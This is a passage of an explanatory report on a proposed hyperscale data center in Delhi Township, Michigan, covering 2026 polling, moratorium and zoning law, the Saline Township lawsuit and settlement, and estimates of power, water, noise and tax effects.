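Nobody is known to have polled Delhi residents on the proposal, but pollsters asked about data centers many times in 2026. In September, a Michigan State University poll found that two in three Michigan residents opposed data centers in their own community (Roth, 2026, *Two in three Michigan residents oppose data centers, IPPSR poll finds*). A Detroit Regional Chamber survey in the spring had found a smaller majority opposed, according to Government Technology.

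National surveys had similar results. The Washington Times (2026) reported on one by Gallup. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center published another in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, and the University of Virginia's National Security Institute published a third in *Data Center Opinion Project*.

| Poll | People asked | What the question was about | Result | Source |
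|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan State University, September | Michigan residents | Data centers in their community | Two in three opposed | Roth |
| EPIC-MRA, September | Michigan voters | Data centers in the state | 62% opposed, 50% strongly | Briscoe |
| Detroit Regional Chamber, April–May | 600 likely Michigan voters | A data center within 25 miles of home | 55% not open to it, about a third open | Government Technology |
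| Gallup, March | US adults | An AI data center in their area | Seven in ten opposed, 27% in favor | The Washington Times |
| University of Pennsylvania, June–July | US adults | New data centers in their area | 61% opposed, 14% in favor | Annenberg Public Policy Center, PhillyVoice |
| University of Virginia | More than 3,200 US adults | A data center in their local area | 65% opposed | National Security Institute |

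Opposition crossed party lines in the EPIC-MRA poll, with 68% of Democrats, 63% of independents and 56% of Republicans against data centers. In a national Quinnipiac University poll, people cited electricity costs, water use and noise, and these concerns outweighed jobs and tax revenue, according to WHTC (2026). Gallup found far more resistance to a local AI data center than to a nuclear power plant, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026).

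Opinion also seems to have hardened during the year. The University of Pennsylvania found that opposition rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Michigan's February and May polls are not similar enough to show how much opinion changed there. *Voters Are Chilly Toward Data Centers, Poll Shows* (Eggert, 2026) reported that only a quarter of voters in the February poll, by the Detroit Regional Chamber, opposed data centers, while nearly two-thirds had no position. But that poll apparently asked about data centers in general, and the May poll asked about one within 25 miles. Many people without a view on the industry will have one about a building near their home.

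Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) surveyed 2,702 registered voters. Fewer than four in ten supported building data centers nationally, and even fewer supported building them in their own communities or near their homes.

Other details of a poll question can matter more than distance. In a Politico/Public First poll about data centers within three miles of people's homes, 53% of Kamala Harris's voters and 33% of Trump's were opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Both figures are well below Gallup's overall result, even though three miles is very close, probably because the poll made it easier to give a neutral answer.

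Some opposition was conditional, which gives LEAP's approach a little support. Voters in the Detroit Regional Chamber's survey became more open to a data center when the caller described safeguards, such as a guarantee that it would not raise electric rates. More than 80% said certain rules were crucial, including a ban on officials signing NDAs. LEAP had already offered to do without NDAs, but it could not yet guarantee much about electricity or water.

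In a University of Michigan survey, 62% of Michigan township officials thought most of their residents would strongly oppose a large data center, and another 17% thought they would oppose it somewhat (CLOSUP, *Residents support for new development of large-scale data center in jurisdiction*). These guesses fit the polls of residents fairly well.

The township reported more than 20 negative comments for each supportive one, and the polls also help explain this imbalance. In Gallup's poll, opponents outnumbered supporters by less than three to one, but 48% of people were strongly opposed and only 7% strongly in favor. If only people with strong views had commented, the ratio would have been about seven to one. Anger at LEAP, or at the calls and mailers, could account for some of the remaining difference, as could supporters' reluctance to speak up.

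If Delhi resembled the country, even the 14% support in the University of Pennsylvania's survey would mean nearly 3,000 adults in favor, far more than the handful who contacted the township. So Dorris was probably right that the comments made residents look more united than they were. But a sound survey would most likely still have found a clear majority against the data center.

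## Could the township have kept the data center out by law?

The township could probably have kept the data center out by law, at least at this site and for the time being. Its moratorium ran until April 2027, the site lacked the zoning that a data center needed, and the board had no intention of changing it. Keeping every large data center out of the township permanently would have been much harder, because Michigan law restricts outright bans on a land use. Lighthouse withdrew before anyone tested either point.

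### The resolution and the moratorium

The resolution of 30 October was not binding, and the board could have repealed it at any later meeting. It might even have hurt the township in a lawsuit. It cited "overwhelming" opposition, but a township that refuses a land use needs a reason connected with the land, such as noise, traffic or a lack of sewer capacity. In the Fortune article *A Michigan farm town voted down plans* (Goldman, 2026), David Landry, a lawyer who defended another township against a data center developer, says, "They just can't say, 'We don't want it.'" Eddie Montemayor's objection to data centers in general would have helped a developer even more, as evidence that the township meant to exclude the whole industry.

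The moratorium had more legal force. In Fruitland Township, Michigan, for example, the *Article XXVIII Data Center Moratorium Ordinance* (2026) stops the township from accepting or processing data center applications for six months or until new zoning rules take effect, whichever comes first. The board can extend the pause. If Delhi's twelve-month version worked the same way, the township could not have considered a rezoning request from Lighthouse before April 2027. Lighthouse could still hold meetings, call residents and negotiate with the landowner.

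Michigan has no statute that authorizes moratoriums. However, courts have upheld moratoriums that were reasonably short and adopted in good faith to protect the public from specific harms, according to *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026), a brief from the Citizens Research Council of Michigan, a nonprofit policy research group. Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who advises municipalities, said in Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking* (2026) that six months to a year is generally defensible. Courts are likely to be skeptical of anything longer than a year, according to *What is a Data Center?*, a page from SEMCOG, southeast Michigan's regional planning council. Delhi's moratorium was therefore already about as long as a township can safely impose, and extending it would be riskier.

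The Citizens Research Council recommends that a moratorium have a narrow target and a written explanation of the threat to public health, safety or welfare. It warns that a moratorium on all data centers may not survive a legal challenge. Small data centers cause few of the problems that worry people about a 1 GW campus. Ellis and Klemm describe Delhi's moratorium as covering "data center development" and don't mention size. If it covered small data centers, a developer could have used that to challenge it.

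A township generally needs an ordinance to suspend rules it adopted by ordinance, so a moratorium adopted only by resolution is easier to challenge.

Developers sometimes sue over these moratoriums. The Citizens Research Council mentions a challenge in the city of Wixom, but also says that a moratorium effectively deterred the developers in Howell Township. *Michigan's Data Center Moment*, by the law firm Varnum, says a moratorium can work "either as a shield or as a sword": some municipalities use the time to write rules, and others use it to discourage a project they dislike. Courts are less likely to accept a moratorium whose real purpose is to make a developer give up, but it may succeed anyway because many developers care most about speed. Delhi's moratorium had only about six months left when Lighthouse appeared, and a lawsuit over it could easily have taken longer.

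A moratorium is much less useful after a project has been approved. Lyon Township adopted a 180-day pause in May 2026, too late to affect Project Flex, which it had already approved. Delhi had acted six months before it heard of Lighthouse.

### How a rezoning request works

Once the moratorium ended, Lighthouse would still have needed the township to rezone the land. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006) sets the main rules for this, and the process usually goes as follows:

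1. **Application.** The landowner, or a buyer with the owner's consent, asks for a different zoning classification. The owner may offer conditions on how it will use and develop the land. The township can accept them, but it cannot demand them as the price of rezoning.
2. **Planning commission.** This appointed body gives public notice, holds a hearing and recommends approval or refusal.
3. **Board vote.** Approval takes a majority of all the members, which means four votes in Delhi even if someone is absent. The board does not have to follow the commission's recommendation.
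4. **Publication.** If the board approves the rezoning, the township publishes a notice within 15 days. The change normally takes effect seven days after that.
5. **Possible referendum.** A registered voter can put the change on hold by filing a notice of intent within those seven days. Opponents then have 30 days from publication to collect enough signatures for a public vote.

Lighthouse would have had a hard time winning the board vote. It needed four of the seven members, and six had just voted against it. Even if the seventh had supported the project, three others would have had to change their minds.

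The referendum would have been another obstacle. Opponents need signatures equal to 15% of the township's total vote in the last election for governor. Michigan elected a governor on 3 November 2026, so that election would have set the number for any rezoning in 2027. If 13,000 people in Delhi voted for governor, for example, opponents would have needed 1,950 signatures. That is a lot to collect in a month, but angry residents could probably have done it.

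Voters can petition for a referendum to overturn a rezoning that the board has approved, but not to overturn a refusal, because a refusal leaves the ordinance unchanged. LEAP planned to let the community decide, but its promise did not include a binding vote. State law already provided for one, but only after the board had approved a rezoning.

The board also could not have handed the decision to LEAP's residents' advisory committee. Michigan State University Extension's guide *Restrictions on Zoning Authority* (2002, revised March 2026) explains that a local board cannot delegate its zoning authority to neighbors or make a rezoning depend on their approval. Residents could have advised the board, and Lighthouse could have chosen to leave if they objected, but the board would still have had to make its own decision for its own reasons.

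Some of LEAP's promises might have been more reliable if the owner had offered them as conditions of the rezoning. An owner could offer to leave a wide buffer beside the housing, for instance. If the township accepts the conditions and nobody meets them in the agreed time, the land returns to its former zoning. The conditions apply to the land, so they would have affected an end user as well as Lighthouse. The $20 million community fund would have fitted better in a separate contract.

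### The rule against exclusionary zoning

Catherine Mullhaupt of the Michigan Townships Association told Michigan Public that officials new to the subject all start by asking "can't we just say no?" The main obstacle is section 207 of the state zoning act, under which a zoning ordinance or decision may not have the effect of totally prohibiting a land use within a township if there is a "demonstrated need" for it in the township or the surrounding area. The rule does not apply if the use is unlawful or the township has no appropriate location for it.

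Michigan has had a rule like this since 1978. According to the Citizens Research Council, legislators were responding to local governments that had effectively banned low-income housing, particularly mobile home parks. The rule stops townships from leaving necessary but unpopular land uses to their neighbors.

A developer in Delhi would first have had to show a total prohibition. Refusing to rezone one site is not a total prohibition if a data center can go elsewhere in the township. Delhi has factories, so it presumably has some industrial land, but it is unclear whether its ordinance allows a data center there. The two sides could also disagree about what counts as the "land use". If a township allowed data centers of up to 20 MW and refused anything larger, it would argue that it had not prohibited data centers, and the developer would argue that it had prohibited hyperscale ones.

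Under the act, the developer would also have had to show a need in the township or "the surrounding area within the state", so the enormous worldwide demand for AI may not be enough. The Citizens Research Council points out that people in Lansing can use a data center hundreds of miles away without noticing the difference. It also says that nobody has directly litigated the question for hyperscale data centers, and that zoning that effectively excludes them might survive a challenge.

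Finally, the township could have argued that it had no appropriate location. That would have been hard to show because the site covered 423 acres beside a highway and factories, although the housing around it would have given the township some evidence for its case.

These uncertainties make the common claim that a Michigan township "cannot ban data centers" a little too strong. Still, a township cannot safely assume that a ban would hold up in court, and it would have to pay lawyers to find out.

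### How a court would review a refusal

A developer can also challenge a refusal on constitutional grounds. Courts generally presume that zoning is valid, so the developer has to show that it isn't. Michigan State University Extension explains that a zoning rule must serve a legitimate public purpose, relate directly to that purpose and be no stricter than necessary. A court would look for the purpose in the township's master plan, which sets out its long-term goals for land use.

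Keeping a very large, constantly humming building away from homes is a legitimate purpose. Delhi would have had a much better case if it had waited for an application, commissioned a noise study and based its refusal on the results.

A landowner can also claim that zoning has taken its property without compensation. When the claim concerns a regulation's effect rather than a physical invasion, the guide describes a taking as a rule that leaves no economically viable use of the land. That would have been hard to argue in Delhi, especially after Gary Dorris praised the site's potential.

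Even if a developer wins in court, the judge normally won't rezone the land. In *Schwartz v City of Flint* (1986), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that courts may not take over a local government's legislative role. But a judge can strike down the existing restriction and forbid the township to interfere with a specific use that the owner has shown to be reasonable, which is nearly as good as a rezoning for a developer that wants to build.

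### What happened in Saline Township

Related Digital wanted Saline Township, a farming community, to rezone 575 acres for a data center whose buildings and equipment would occupy 250 acres. The planning commission recommended against the rezoning, and the board voted 4-1 to refuse it on 10 September 2025. Related Digital sued the township, and construction vehicles were on the land about two months after the vote.

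Treasurer Jennifer Zink said that the fire department and emergency responders were not ready for such a project and that it conflicted with the master plan, Planet Detroit reported. She also argued that demand for data centers was regional and not specific to the township. That was probably the weakest of her arguments, because need in the surrounding area also counts under the zoning act.

The clerk, Kelly Marion, cast the only vote in favor. She told Goldman that her vote did not reflect support for the data center. She did not think the township could win a lawsuit, and the developer seemed to be preparing for one.

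Related Digital and the landowners sued on 12 September, two days after the vote. They alleged exclusionary zoning, arguing that the township had no industrial land and therefore nowhere a data center could be built. According to *Data Center Zoning Considerations* (Anema, 2026), a lawyer's presentation to the Michigan Townships Association's conference, the ordinance did contain an industrial and research district that would have allowed one. Both accounts can be true if the ordinance defined the district but the township had not zoned any land for it.

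The township settled within weeks. Its annual budget was about $1 million, and its insurer would cover its legal defense only up to a limit. Marion said that if the township kept fighting and lost, homeowners might have had to pay tens of thousands of dollars in tax assessments. The lawyers also warned that the developer could bypass the township by working with the University of Michigan, which does not need local zoning approval.

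The settlement took the form of a consent judgment, an agreement that a court enters as its order. It let Related Digital build the data center, and in return the company accepted several obligations:

- It would pay about $14 million: $8 million for fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for a community fund. (The Citizens Research Council gives $2 million for farmland, but the larger figure matches the total.) The payments depended on a property tax abatement.
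- It would use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the water and so needs little of it.
- It would meet noise and landscaping requirements.
- It would accept limits on expanding the site.

Before the vote, the company had offered $3.2 million, most of it for emergency services and a community fund, with a small amount for historic cemeteries. After refusing, the township got more than four times the company's offer and terms that a court could enforce, though this was little comfort to residents who simply did not want a data center.

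Related Digital was moving earth by November. Planet Detroit later reported that full construction began in February 2026. In April, Related Digital said it had secured financing for what was now a $16 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle.

Kathryn Haushalter, who lives across the road from the site, asked in December to join the lawsuit as a defendant and challenge the settlement. She argued that the board had not properly approved it in a public meeting. A judge refused her request in February, saying that it came too late and that undoing the settlement would be difficult. The judge also pointed to a video of the board voting in an open meeting.

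The settlement also prevented a referendum. On 14 January 2026, the board changed the site's zoning to industrial because it believed the court had ordered it to. ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* reported that the board later reversed the change. Landry, the township's lawyer, explained that a court cannot order a municipality to zone land in a particular way. The consent judgment allowed the data center while the land stayed zoned as agricultural, and without a rezoning residents had nothing to petition against.

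Officials across Michigan rightly took Saline as a warning. It is a warning about the cost of a lawsuit more than about the law, because no judge ever decided whether Saline's refusal was illegal, and Saline might have won.

### How Delhi's position differed

In both Delhi and Saline, the site needed rezoning, residents strongly opposed the plan, and the board voted against it by a large margin. A determined developer could have tried the same lawsuit in Delhi.

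The most important difference is that nobody had applied for anything in Delhi. Saline's board had refused a specific request, which gave the developer a decision to challenge, while Delhi's board had only stated an opinion. A court would probably have told Lighthouse to apply first, and the moratorium would have delayed the application. Lighthouse also had no end user, so it would have had trouble describing the data center it wanted a judge to allow.

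Delhi was also better prepared than Saline, which had no rules for data centers and no moratorium when the application arrived. Anema concludes from the case that "rural character" and a master plan will not protect a township, and that it should write an ordinance, with a moratorium if it needs more time. Delhi had at least adopted a moratorium. It probably also had industrial land, which would have weakened a claim of total exclusion. With about 28,000 residents, it could spread legal costs much more widely than a small farming township, though a long lawsuit would still have hurt.

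Delhi may have been in a weaker position than Saline in one respect. Saline could describe its site as prime farmland to be preserved under its master plan, whereas the Delhi site's name, Holt Economic Opportunity Park, suggests that someone expected businesses there. If Delhi's master plan provides for industry on the site, the board would have had to explain why a data center was worse than a factory.

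### Rules that could replace the moratorium

The township could strengthen its position by adopting permanent rules before April 2027. Anema recommends allowing data centers "somewhere, but not everywhere" and treating them as special land uses, which a zoning district permits only if the applicant meets listed standards, for example on noise, cooling, lighting and traffic. Developers must realistically be able to meet the standards, or a court may treat them as a disguised ban.

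This approach is easier to defend than a blanket refusal, but the township must approve any application that meets its standards, even if residents still oppose the project. An individual special land use decision is also not subject to referendum, though residents could still petition against the zoning amendment that creates the rules.

Delhi would have good reason to be especially concerned about noise. Sarah Mills, who studies land use planning at the University of Michigan, notes that houses have grown up around many once-isolated industrial districts, so it can make sense to limit noise at their edges (WKAR (2026)). The Delhi site is similar, with apartments and houses near its factories.

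Patterson called six months to a year a "pretty tight timeline" for the studies and drafting that good rules require. Brian Connolly, a lawyer and University of Michigan professor, told Planet Detroit that rural townships in particular are short of resources for this work. Delhi is larger than most of them, but by early December it had used about eight of its twelve months.

### Ypsilanti Township and the University of Michigan

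A township cannot use zoning to block a project whose owner is exempt from it. The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory, plan a computing center costing about $1.2 billion in Ypsilanti Township, east of Ann Arbor. The university does not need the township's approval because public universities are exempt from local zoning, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers* (2026).

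The township has been looking for other ways to stop the project. In August 2025, its board asked the university to move the center elsewhere in the township. By 31 March 2026, the board opposed the center anywhere in the township. These resolutions had no more legal force than Delhi's, and the university continued with the project.

Then, on 15 April, the township's board unanimously asked the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority, which provides the area's water and sewer service, to stop making commitments to data centers. A week later, the authority agreed to a 12-month pause while it studies how data centers would affect its system and existing customers (Finch, 2026, *Ypsilanti Utility Approves Data Center Moratorium*). The authority is separate from the township, but the township's supervisor, Brenda Stumbo, and one township trustee sit on the authority's board.

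The available figures don't really support Stumbo's claim that two large data centers could take up the authority's capacity "just like that". The university expected to use up to 500,000 gallons of water a day, and another proposed data center in the area might use 1 million. The authority's director put spare wastewater capacity at 4 to 5 million gallons a day, so together the two projects would use about a third of it, or less if some of the water evaporated during cooling. That is still a large share for two customers, and the authority's last wastewater plan dates from 2018, so a study was reasonable. But a court might ask why the pause applied to computing centers and not to other heavy users of water. The university called the pause "discriminatory" and threatened legal action, according to 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium*.

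In August 2026, the university chose a site on Textile Road. Ypsilanti Township's board responded on 18 August by voting unanimously for a 180-day moratorium on major electrical infrastructure, including the kind of substations the center would need (Braddock, 2026, *Ypsilanti Township approves moratorium on large utility structures*, WXYZ Detroit). The board asked the power companies to use the time to study noise and the effects on existing customers.

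This was a way to reach an owner the township could not regulate directly, but it may not survive a legal challenge. Michigan State University Extension notes that local zoning in Michigan cannot regulate electric transmission lines, though the township may have more room to regulate substations. The pause lasts six months, a short time for a project of this size, and will end in mid-February 2027 unless the board extends it.

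Delhi didn't need such indirect methods, because Lighthouse was a private company and had to follow local zoning. A partnership with a university could have changed that. Michigan State University is a few miles away, but nobody is known to have suggested it as a partner.

### Augusta Township's referendum

In Augusta Township, also near Ann Arbor, the board approved the rezoning of 522 acres for a $1 billion data center by the developer Thor Equities, despite strong opposition from residents. Residents then gathered 957 signatures for a referendum on the rezoning.

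That was comfortably more than the 565 or so signatures they needed. A zoning referendum requires signatures equal to 15% of the local votes for governor. Recalling a Michigan official requires 25%, which was 941 signatures in Augusta.

Residents had gathered the petition signatures by September 2025, and the township scheduled the vote for 4 August 2026. A valid petition keeps a rezoning from taking effect until voters approve it, so this one held up the project for most of a year regardless of the result. Such a delay can be almost as bad for a developer in a hurry as losing the vote.

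Residents also tried to remove the board members who had voted for the rezoning, and the members went to court over the wording of the recall petition. Recalls have been harder to use than referendums. In Lyon Township, the county election commission rejected all 23 petitions in opponents' second attempt because the wording was unclear. In August, Figueroa Nogueira (2026) found in *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* that recall campaigns elsewhere in the state were also struggling to reach the ballot. A successful recall would change who votes on the next rezoning but would not cancel an existing one.

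### Bills in the state legislature

Michigan legislators proposed several changes in 2026, most of which would have added state rules without giving townships a clear right to refuse.

On 26 February, Republicans and Democrats in the Michigan House introduced bills to pause approvals of large data centers until 1 April 2027, WKAR (2026) reported. Senators also proposed a one-year statewide pause. Either pause would have given townships some protection from pressure and lawsuits while it lasted. But it would also have limited local control, because townships that wanted a data center could not have approved one.

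Senate Democrats introduced a different package of eight bills in June that would cap data centers' water use, make them pay the cost of supplying their energy, and bar local officials from signing non-disclosure agreements about them. The sponsors preferred to leave moratoriums to local governments, according to The Livingston Post's *Michigan lawmakers, local officials and residents renew push*. House Democrats proposed transparency and community benefit requirements later that month, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan House Democrats pitch transparency, community benefit requirements for data centers* (2026). A legal requirement to provide community benefits could strengthen a township's negotiating position, particularly with a developer that has not yet found an end user.

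Governor Gretchen Whitmer proposed similar ideas in July, according to Michigan Public's *Whitmer data center proposal echoes legislative Dem plans* (2026). Some campaigners wanted a halt until these safeguards were in place, and New York had recently approved a statewide pause. State Representative Joey Andrews, a Democrat, told Michigan Public (2026) that the legislature could do more but should focus on "guardrails".

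None of these bills is known to have become law by early December 2026, and none is known to change the rule against exclusionary zoning. If that rule remains, Delhi will need zoning it can defend in court once its moratorium expires.

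## What would a data center of this size have brought to the area?

Lighthouse had no design for the Delhi site, so nobody can work out exactly how much water the data center would have used, how loud it would have been or how many people it would have employed. Its announced size and price still allow rough estimates, especially when it is compared with larger projects elsewhere in Michigan. The most useful comparison is "The Barn", the Oracle and OpenAI data center in Saline Township, because regulators and reporters have published many details of its electricity contract and taxes.

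### Electricity

A 700 MW data center running at full power all year would use about 6.1 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 6.1 billion kilowatt-hours. A 1 GW data center would use about 8.8 TWh. Data centers rarely run at full power all year, so an average load of 80% is more realistic. At that load, the smaller data center would use 4.9 TWh and the larger one 7.0 TWh.

The average American home uses about 30 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Michigan Public's *Data centers in Michigan* (2025), or nearly 11,000 a year. At 80% load, the Delhi data center would have used as much electricity as 450,000 to 640,000 average American homes. Michigan homes use less, roughly 8,000 kilowatt-hours a year, partly because most heat with gas, so the data center's use would have equaled that of about 610,000 to 880,000 Michigan homes. Ingham County has about 120,000 households.

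It is unclear which utility would have supplied this power. The city-owned Lansing Board of Water & Light and the much larger, investor-owned Consumers Energy each serve parts of Delhi Township. The Board of Water & Light sells roughly 2 TWh a year, so the data center would have used two to four times as much as all its existing customers together. Consumers Energy sells around 35 TWh a year, and the data center would have added 14% to 20% to its sales. Consumers was therefore the more natural supplier, although the Board of Water & Light could have tried to buy the extra power from other producers.

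The choice of utility mattered to residents because the Michigan Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, sets rates for Consumers Energy but not for city-owned utilities. If the Board of Water & Light had served the site, its own board would have had to write most of the protections described below.

### How one customer can change everyone's bills

A utility has large fixed costs, such as power plants and transmission lines, that stay much the same however much electricity it sells. If every customer pays the same rate, a hypothetical utility with fixed costs of $1 billion a year and annual sales of 10 TWh has to collect 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs.

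Suppose a data center then buys another 5 TWh a year. If serving it adds $200 million a year in fixed costs, the utility can spread $1.2 billion over 15 TWh and charge 8 cents per kWh, so everyone's bill falls. If the utility has to build expensive new power plants and the extra cost is $800 million a year, the charge rises to 12 cents. Even in the first case, if the data center closes after the utility has spent the money, the other customers have to cover the $1.2 billion over 10 TWh, which also comes to 12 cents.

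Michigan's rules mostly address this last danger. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves terms of service between Consumers Energy and data centers* (2025) sets out terms for any Consumers Energy customer that needs 100 MW or more. Consumers had only one customer that large at the time. The biggest customer on its ordinary rate for large businesses used 28 MW, and the Delhi data center would have needed at least 25 times as much power.

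A month later, the commission approved separate contracts for DTE Electric, which serves the Detroit area, to supply 1,383 MW to the Saline data center. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025) lists terms that are stricter in some respects.

| | Consumers Energy's rules | DTE's Saline contract |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | 15 years | 19 years |
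| Minimum payment | 80% of contracted demand, even if the customer uses less | 80% of contracted demand, even if the customer uses less |
| Payment for leaving early | The minimum bill for every month left on the contract | Up to 10 years of minimum bills |
| Protection against other costs | Consumers must show that other customers do not subsidize the data center | DTE must absorb any costs it cannot recover from the data center |

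Under the Consumers rules, a 700 MW data center would have had to pay for at least 560 MW once it reached full service, which could take up to five years. For example, if its minimum bill were $10 million a month and it left after five years, it would owe an exit fee of $1.2 billion for the remaining ten years. Consumers would have to try to reduce that fee by finding other uses for the capacity. The data center would also have to put up collateral, by default half of the exit fee, in case it could not pay.

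Collateral would have been particularly important in Delhi. Lighthouse had no end user, and a small development company could promise a billion-dollar exit fee without being able to pay it.

In the Saline case, the commission also required DTE to cut the data center's power before anyone else's in an emergency shortage. However, Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Data Centers in Michigan* (2026) explains that homes usually lose power because of a fault in the local distribution grid, while hyperscale data centers usually connect directly to the high-voltage transmission grid. A data center in Delhi would therefore probably not have made these local faults more likely.

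### The dispute over rates

Attorney General Dana Nessel warned of an "economic catastrophe" if data centers made electricity unaffordable for businesses and residents, Michigan Public reported. She also opposed DTE's request for a quick review of the Saline contracts, according to CBS News.

The quick review was an *ex parte* case, in which the commission can decide without hearing formal evidence and arguments from other parties. Critics wanted a contested case, which allows outside groups to intervene and challenge the utility's evidence. The commission replied that the contracts would not raise other customers' costs, so state law allowed the quicker procedure. That reasoning is a little circular, because critics wanted to examine whether the contracts would raise those costs. The commission held a public hearing and heard from thousands of people. Delhi residents could have faced the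 same problem, since the commission told Consumers to file an *ex parte* case for each very large customer.

Environmental groups had mixed views of the Consumers rules. Earthjustice's *Michigan regulators approve the state's first data center tariff provisions* called them an important first step toward protecting customers. NRDC's *Michigan Establishes New Rate for Large Energy Users Like Data Centers* objected that they did not ensure that the new customers would run on clean energy. The commission had left that question to other proceedings. It will decide how to divide the utility's costs among different kinds of customers in ordinary rate cases. In the invented example above, that decision could matter as much as the length of the contract.

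The utilities argue that large customers benefit their other customers. DTE calculated that the Saline contracts would bring its other customers a net benefit of about $300 million, though it is unclear over how many years. DTE said Google would pay the full cost of service for its planned data center in Van Buren Township and support 450 MW of energy storage and 1,600 MW of renewable power, Michigan Public reported.

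This has some independent support. A University of Michigan expert told WKAR (2025) that a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report had found that data centers were holding rates down in Virginia. In October 2026, *Fact check* (Newman, 2026) reported that, according to experts, data centers were not raising Michigan's electricity rates, "at least not yet". This is weak evidence about the future, because the state's first hyperscale data center was still under construction. The Citizens Research Council thinks other customers in some states probably did pay part of the cost of serving data centers, but that this explains only a fraction of recent rate increases.

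The effect on Delhi would probably have depended mainly on the cost of new power plants. Consumers Energy had 15 GW of possible data center demand in its pipeline in early 2025, according to NRDC. One data center may be able to use spare capacity, but several arriving together are much more likely to require new plants. A researcher told News From The States that a data center can reduce that need by using less power when the grid is near its limit.

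### Water

A data center's water use depends mainly on how it cools its computers. In evaporative cooling, some of the water turns to vapor and carries heat into the air, so the operator has to keep replacing it. A closed-loop system like Saline's releases the heat through fans or chillers instead, which generally takes more electricity. The Graham Sustainability Institute's *Data Center Guidebook* (2026) advises local governments about this trade-off.

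Water use varies widely among data centers. WKAR gives a figure of up to 5 million gallons a day for hyperscale data centers. The Saline data center will not use evaporative cooling, according to Bridge Michigan's *From soybeans to servers*. FOX 2 Detroit's *Massive data center plans in Van Buren Township move forward, despite pushback* reported two to three million gallons a day for what was then a 1 GW plan.

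At the Van Buren rate, a 700 MW data center would use 1.4 to 2.1 million gallons of water a day, and a 1 GW one up to 3 million. Americans each use roughly 80 gallons a day at home, so Delhi's residents together use a little over 2 million. Nobody had made the choice that would determine the data center's water use, so it could have used almost none or about as much as all the township's homes combined.

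The Citizens Research Council considers data centers unlikely to threaten Michigan's water resources, but this statewide assessment does not settle the question for Delhi. Van Buren Township gets its water from the Great Lakes Water Authority, while the Lansing area relies on wells. If the Delhi data center had relied heavily on evaporative cooling, a study would have been needed to determine whether the wells and the aquifer could supply enough water.

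Kevin McNamara, Van Buren's supervisor, argued that Google would lower residents' water rates because it would buy a lot of water without needing much new pipe. Utilities make the same argument about electricity, and both arguments fail if the supplier has to build more than it expected.

### Noise, generators and land

Noise would probably have been the most serious problem for people living near the site. The Citizens Research Council considers many fears about data centers exaggerated, but it calls noise their largest potential harm. People who live near data centers often describe a continuous low drone that they feel as much as hear. Factories have often been far from homes or quieter at night, but data centers run near full capacity around the clock. The council warns that long exposure to noise can cause chronic stress, which raises the risk of high blood pressure, heart disease and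 depression.

A data center can disturb its neighbors without breaking a local noise limit. Many ordinances measure sound in A-weighted decibels, a scale that gives less weight to low notes because people hear them less well. A 65-decibel hum at 63 hertz, close to the lowest note on a cello, counts as only about 39 on that scale, so it would not violate a nighttime limit of 50. Michigan has no statewide noise standard for data centers, so Delhi would have had to write its own rules that covered low frequencies. Because there is housing around the site, it would have needed those rules before the developer chose cooling equipment or building locations.

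Backup generators are louder still and pollute the air, but they run much less often. Christy McGillivray of the Sierra Club told Busse and Dhandapani that data centers can have hundreds or even thousands of diesel generators. Delhi's could plausibly have had hundreds, since backing up 700 MW with 3 MW generators would take more than 230. The Citizens Research Council notes that data centers rarely need backup power. But operators test the generators regularly, and a long regional blackout could have left many diesel engines running near homes.

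Other likely nuisances include bright lighting and, during construction, dust and heavy trucks, according to Wayne Forward (2026), a guide for communities in Wayne County.

Loss of farmland was a much bigger issue in Saline, where the developers plan to preserve 750 acres of open space. The Delhi site already lay among factories and housing, and it is unclear how much of it anyone farmed. The decommissioning fund required by the Saline settlement, mentioned in Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center*, is a more relevant precedent for Delhi. Such a fund helps pay to clear a site if the data center closes. A township has a particularly good reason to ask for this fund if it does not know who will run the data center.

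### What happened to Saline's tax break

Property tax is the main lasting benefit a data center can bring to an area, but a tax abatement can remove much of it. The 2025 settlement of the Saline lawsuit required the township to approve a 50% abatement for 12 years. The project's stated value at the time was $4.8 billion.

By July 2026, Oracle was asking for the same percentage on a value of $43 billion. The abatement would have saved the project $147 million a year. Gardner (2026) wrote in *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask* that it appeared to be the largest local tax abatement in Michigan's history.

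On 14 July, the township board limited the abatement to the original $4.8 billion, which cut its value to less than $20 million a year, Bridge Michigan reported. The township's lawyer advised that the limit violated the settlement, and on 17 July the trustees voted unanimously for the full abatement before a mostly hostile crowd, according to WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026). They kept a "clawback" that requires repayment if the project does not meet certain conditions, according to Planet Detroit (2026).

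The State Tax Commission also has to approve such abatements. In August, lawyer Ellis Boal asked it to refuse this one, arguing that the township had not held a required public hearing. The township's published minutes record a hearing, but Boal says a video shows otherwise, according to WEMU's *Attorney challenges Saline Township tax break for Oracle's data center* (2026). The commission is not known to have ruled by early December.

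Saline was under heavy legal pressure, but it arguably made a mistake by agreeing to a percentage with no dollar limit. The value then rose ninefold. Delhi would have faced the same risk, because a developer without an end user cannot know what equipment that user will install.

### Was the $50 million estimate for Delhi realistic?

The Saline figures can be used to test the backers' estimate of $50 million in added taxes. Bridge Michigan reported that the $43 billion Saline data center would generate about $294 million a year in property tax before the abatement, or roughly 0.68% of its value. The table below applies that rate to Delhi. The first row uses the announced price of the Delhi project. The other two assume that the finished data center would have been worth as much per megawatt as Saline's, about $31 million, a figure that presumably includes the computers.

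| Assumed value of the Delhi data center | Property tax per year | With a 50% abatement |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (announced price) | $68 million | $34 million |
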